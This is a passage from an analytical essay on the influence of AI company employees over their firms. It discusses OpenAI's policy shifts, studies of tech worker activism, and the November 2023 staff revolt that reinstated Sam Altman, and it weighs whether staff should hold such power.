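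Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the US government. That would have been a better test of the staff's power, because the companies would have had to give something up. As far as the public record shows, nobody had built the international tools by early December.

### OpenAI's political spending and the state bills

Staff pressure also seems to have influenced OpenAI's political activity. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation and candidates who supported it towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

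An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different reason, saying that the company has a lot of internal debate but that its policy positions are ultimately driven by "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast it is advancing. People close to the AI companies gave Curi a third explanation, that executives had noticed the political backlash, concluded that some regulation was inevitable and decided to shape it in their favour.

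All three explanations fit the timing, because within a few weeks the summer's security incidents alarmed researchers, gave executives new information about their models and turned politicians against the industry. The staff who claim credit have an interest in being seen as influential, and the company has an interest in not looking as if its employees run it. Brockman's decision is the best evidence for staff influence, since researchers had criticised that particular group and he stopped a particular payment. But he may have stopped it because press coverage had made the donation embarrassing.

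### How researchers have studied staff activism

Belfield lists five conditions that help workers bargain: the nature of the product, the rules for negotiating, how much production depends on skilled people, the supply of and demand for labour, and commitment to collective action. In 2020 he thought all of these except the negotiating rules favoured AI staff. Few staff belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet. IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* puts union membership in American professional and technical services at 1.3%.

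He based this on examples from weapons, ethics and workplace organising, chosen to be "broadly illustrative". They include several famous victories, so they can show how a campaign might succeed but not how often campaigns do. Boag and colleagues criticise him for relying on a handful of cases and say he has no convincing theory of why some campaigns win and others lose.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) uses a larger and more systematic collection of cases. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for collective action by technology workers between 2010 and 2020. They found more than 300 cases, of which 25 involved AI, and ten of those were protests against specific corporate contracts. Their definition of an AI worker includes delivery drivers managed by an algorithm, so many of the workers in these cases had little in common with a researcher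 at OpenAI. The study explains why workers act but does not measure whether they succeed.

Boag and colleagues coded 150 actions from the same archive. Nearly half (73) were letters or petitions, 11 were protest strikes, and none was a strike by a majority of the workforce. They write that in 2017 and 2018, 1–3% of a company's staff could sometimes win by creating bad publicity. Companies then learned that they could wait out a letter if nothing followed it, which in the formula above means that *q* was small.

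The archive is also biased, because it contains only actions that reached the press, mostly in English and mostly in the United States. It misses small petitions that failed and were forgotten, which makes the success rate look higher than it is. It also misses projects that managers quietly dropped after staff objected in private, which makes the rate look lower. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The table gives five further cases from the two studies, with their outcomes.

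| Case | Demand | Support | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never Again pledge, 2016 | Refuse to build databases that target people by religion or national origin | 2,843 technology workers | Several large companies made similar commitments, and the government did not pursue a registry of Muslims |
| Google's AI council, 2019 | Remove the head of a conservative think tank | 2,556 signatures | Google dissolved the council |
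| Microsoft's army headsets, 2019 | Cancel a $479 million contract | 290 signatures | Microsoft kept the contract |
| GitHub and immigration enforcement, 2019 | Cancel a government contract | Hundreds of staff and over 700 outside developers | GitHub kept the contract |
| Amazon and climate change, 2019 | Report on the company's climate plans | Employees backed a shareholder resolution | Shareholders rejected it by 70% to 30%, but Amazon later made a climate pledge |

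Staff won most easily when the company had little to lose by agreeing. Google dropped an unpaid advisory council, and the companies that refused to build a Muslim registry had no contract for one. Microsoft, which had $479 million at stake, did not give in. The pattern fits McAlevey's rule, but a few cases that made the news cannot establish it. These studies also predate ChatGPT and the very large shareholdings that many AI researchers now have.

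### OpenAI in November 2023

The most powerful collective action by AI staff so far was to defend their chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and the nonprofit's mission was to benefit humanity rather than investors. The board was the closest thing OpenAI had to a forum in Bovens's sense.

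By the following Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman, who had quit in protest. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

Every condition for success was present. The staff were scarce and almost unanimous, and they demanded the return of specific people. Microsoft had promised them all jobs, which made their threat to leave credible. The formula understates that threat because it only adds up individual departures, and a company that loses nine in ten employees practically ceases to exist.

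They also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. For example, if an employee hoped to sell $2 million in shares and thought Altman's return would raise the chance of a sale from 20% to 90%, signing a letter that brought him back would be worth 0.7 × $2 million = $1.4 million to her.

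But she might have signed without any shares. The board had given staff almost no evidence against Altman, and many of them admired him. The letter accused the directors of incompetence and complained that they had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That would have sounded reckless to someone who believed OpenAI was doing good.

Fear is another possible explanation. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that staff had been led to believe they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. She also said people were afraid to go against him because they had seen him retaliate. She was a party to the dispute, but a public list of signatures puts pressure on anyone who hasn't signed, especially once most colleagues have.

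Loyalty, money, fear and honest disagreement with the board would all lead people to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show which mattered most. A comparison of signing rates between recent recruits with few vested shares and early employees with many would help, but nobody appears to have published one. Most people probably had more than one motive and could not have said which was decisive.

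The evidence on whether the staff were right about Altman is mixed. In March 2024, a law firm's review for the new board found that he was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety, and that his conduct did not require removing him. But Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal and then signed the staff letter, testified in 2025 that before the dismissal he had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The staff who signed the letter had not seen the memo.

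The staff therefore overruled the board while knowing less than it did about the dispute. The open letter of 2024 depends on the opposite situation, in which staff know something that the people with power do not. Toner and her colleagues bear much of the blame for the staff's lack of information, because they asked 770 people to accept a drastic decision without telling them why. Even so, the outcome weakened the only body inside the company that could dismiss its chief executive. Any later board would know that the staff might reverse a dismissal within five days.

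This is the strongest evidence against premise 5, that what staff press for serves the public. It does not prove that the public lost, because a sudden collapse of OpenAI might have sent its staff and technology to Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board. But the staff could impose their choice whether or not it served the public, and they had a large financial interest in one outcome.

### Whether staff should have such power

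Owning shares gives staff a reason to oppose anything that would lower the company's value, including a strict law or a long delay. It also makes a demand more convincing when staff don't stand to profit from it. Google's staff gained nothing financially by opposing Maven, and researchers who ask for slower development may lose money if they get it. One has to check whether they really would, though, because an international limit on AI development could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

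AI staff also aren't typical of the public. People who think nobody should build advanced AI mostly don't apply, and staff who come to think so tend to leave. Compared with the public, those who remain may be more hopeful about the technology, or more worried about extinction and less worried about jobs. Even if they owned no shares in their companies, a vote among them would not settle what everyone else should want.

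Employees are also unelected. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this point in 2019 when he defended the army headset contract, saying that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. An employee who blocks a military project may be frustrating a policy that voters chose. Nadella's argument is weaker where the law has not caught up with the technology, because elected officials may never have decided the question. The argument also serves Microsoft's interests, since the company profits from the contract.

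Policymakers in Washington are frustrated with AI companies that oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another, according to Curi. One source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. A senator who negotiates with OpenAI's lobbyists can't be sure that its scientists will accept the deal, which slows bargaining. But a company that always presents a single position may only be hiding its scientists' objections, and a legislator writing a safety law would be better off hearing them.

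The usual reply to these objections is that staff should supply information and leave policy to others. This division works very well for individual warnings, which need no mandate and which a regulator can check. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that workers claim a say on three grounds: that a system harms them, that they have a right to control what their labour produces, and that they know the system well. Their knowledge is an excellent reason to listen to them, but it is not a good reason to let them decide, because people can know how a model behaves without knowing how much risk the public should accept.

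The reply only partly covers refusals to work. A person who won't build weapons needs nobody's permission to stop, and the government can still find someone else, as it did with Maven. But if so many people refuse together, across every company able to do the work, that nobody can replace them, they are deciding policy, whether or not they mean to. One can defend that as an emergency measure if the alternative is a catastrophe that no official has the power to prevent, but everyone who organises such a refusal will believe they face one.

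The distinction does not cover threats to leave, because a threat shows only how strongly the staff feel. A more useful test for such cases is whether the pressure helps an accountable body decide or takes the decision away from it. When OpenAI's researchers pushed the company to support an audit bill, elected legislators still had to vote on it, and the audits would give officials facts they now lack. *Pacing the Frontier* likewise asked a government to act. In November 2023, by contrast, the staff used their power to remove directors who had just tried to exercise the board's authority.

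With nine in ten employees ready to leave, the staff could instead have demanded that the board show its evidence to an independent investigator within two weeks, that the share sale be postponed, and that neither Altman nor the directors be permanently removed until the investigator had reported. The settlement did include an independent review, but Altman had been back in charge for more than three months by the time it reported.
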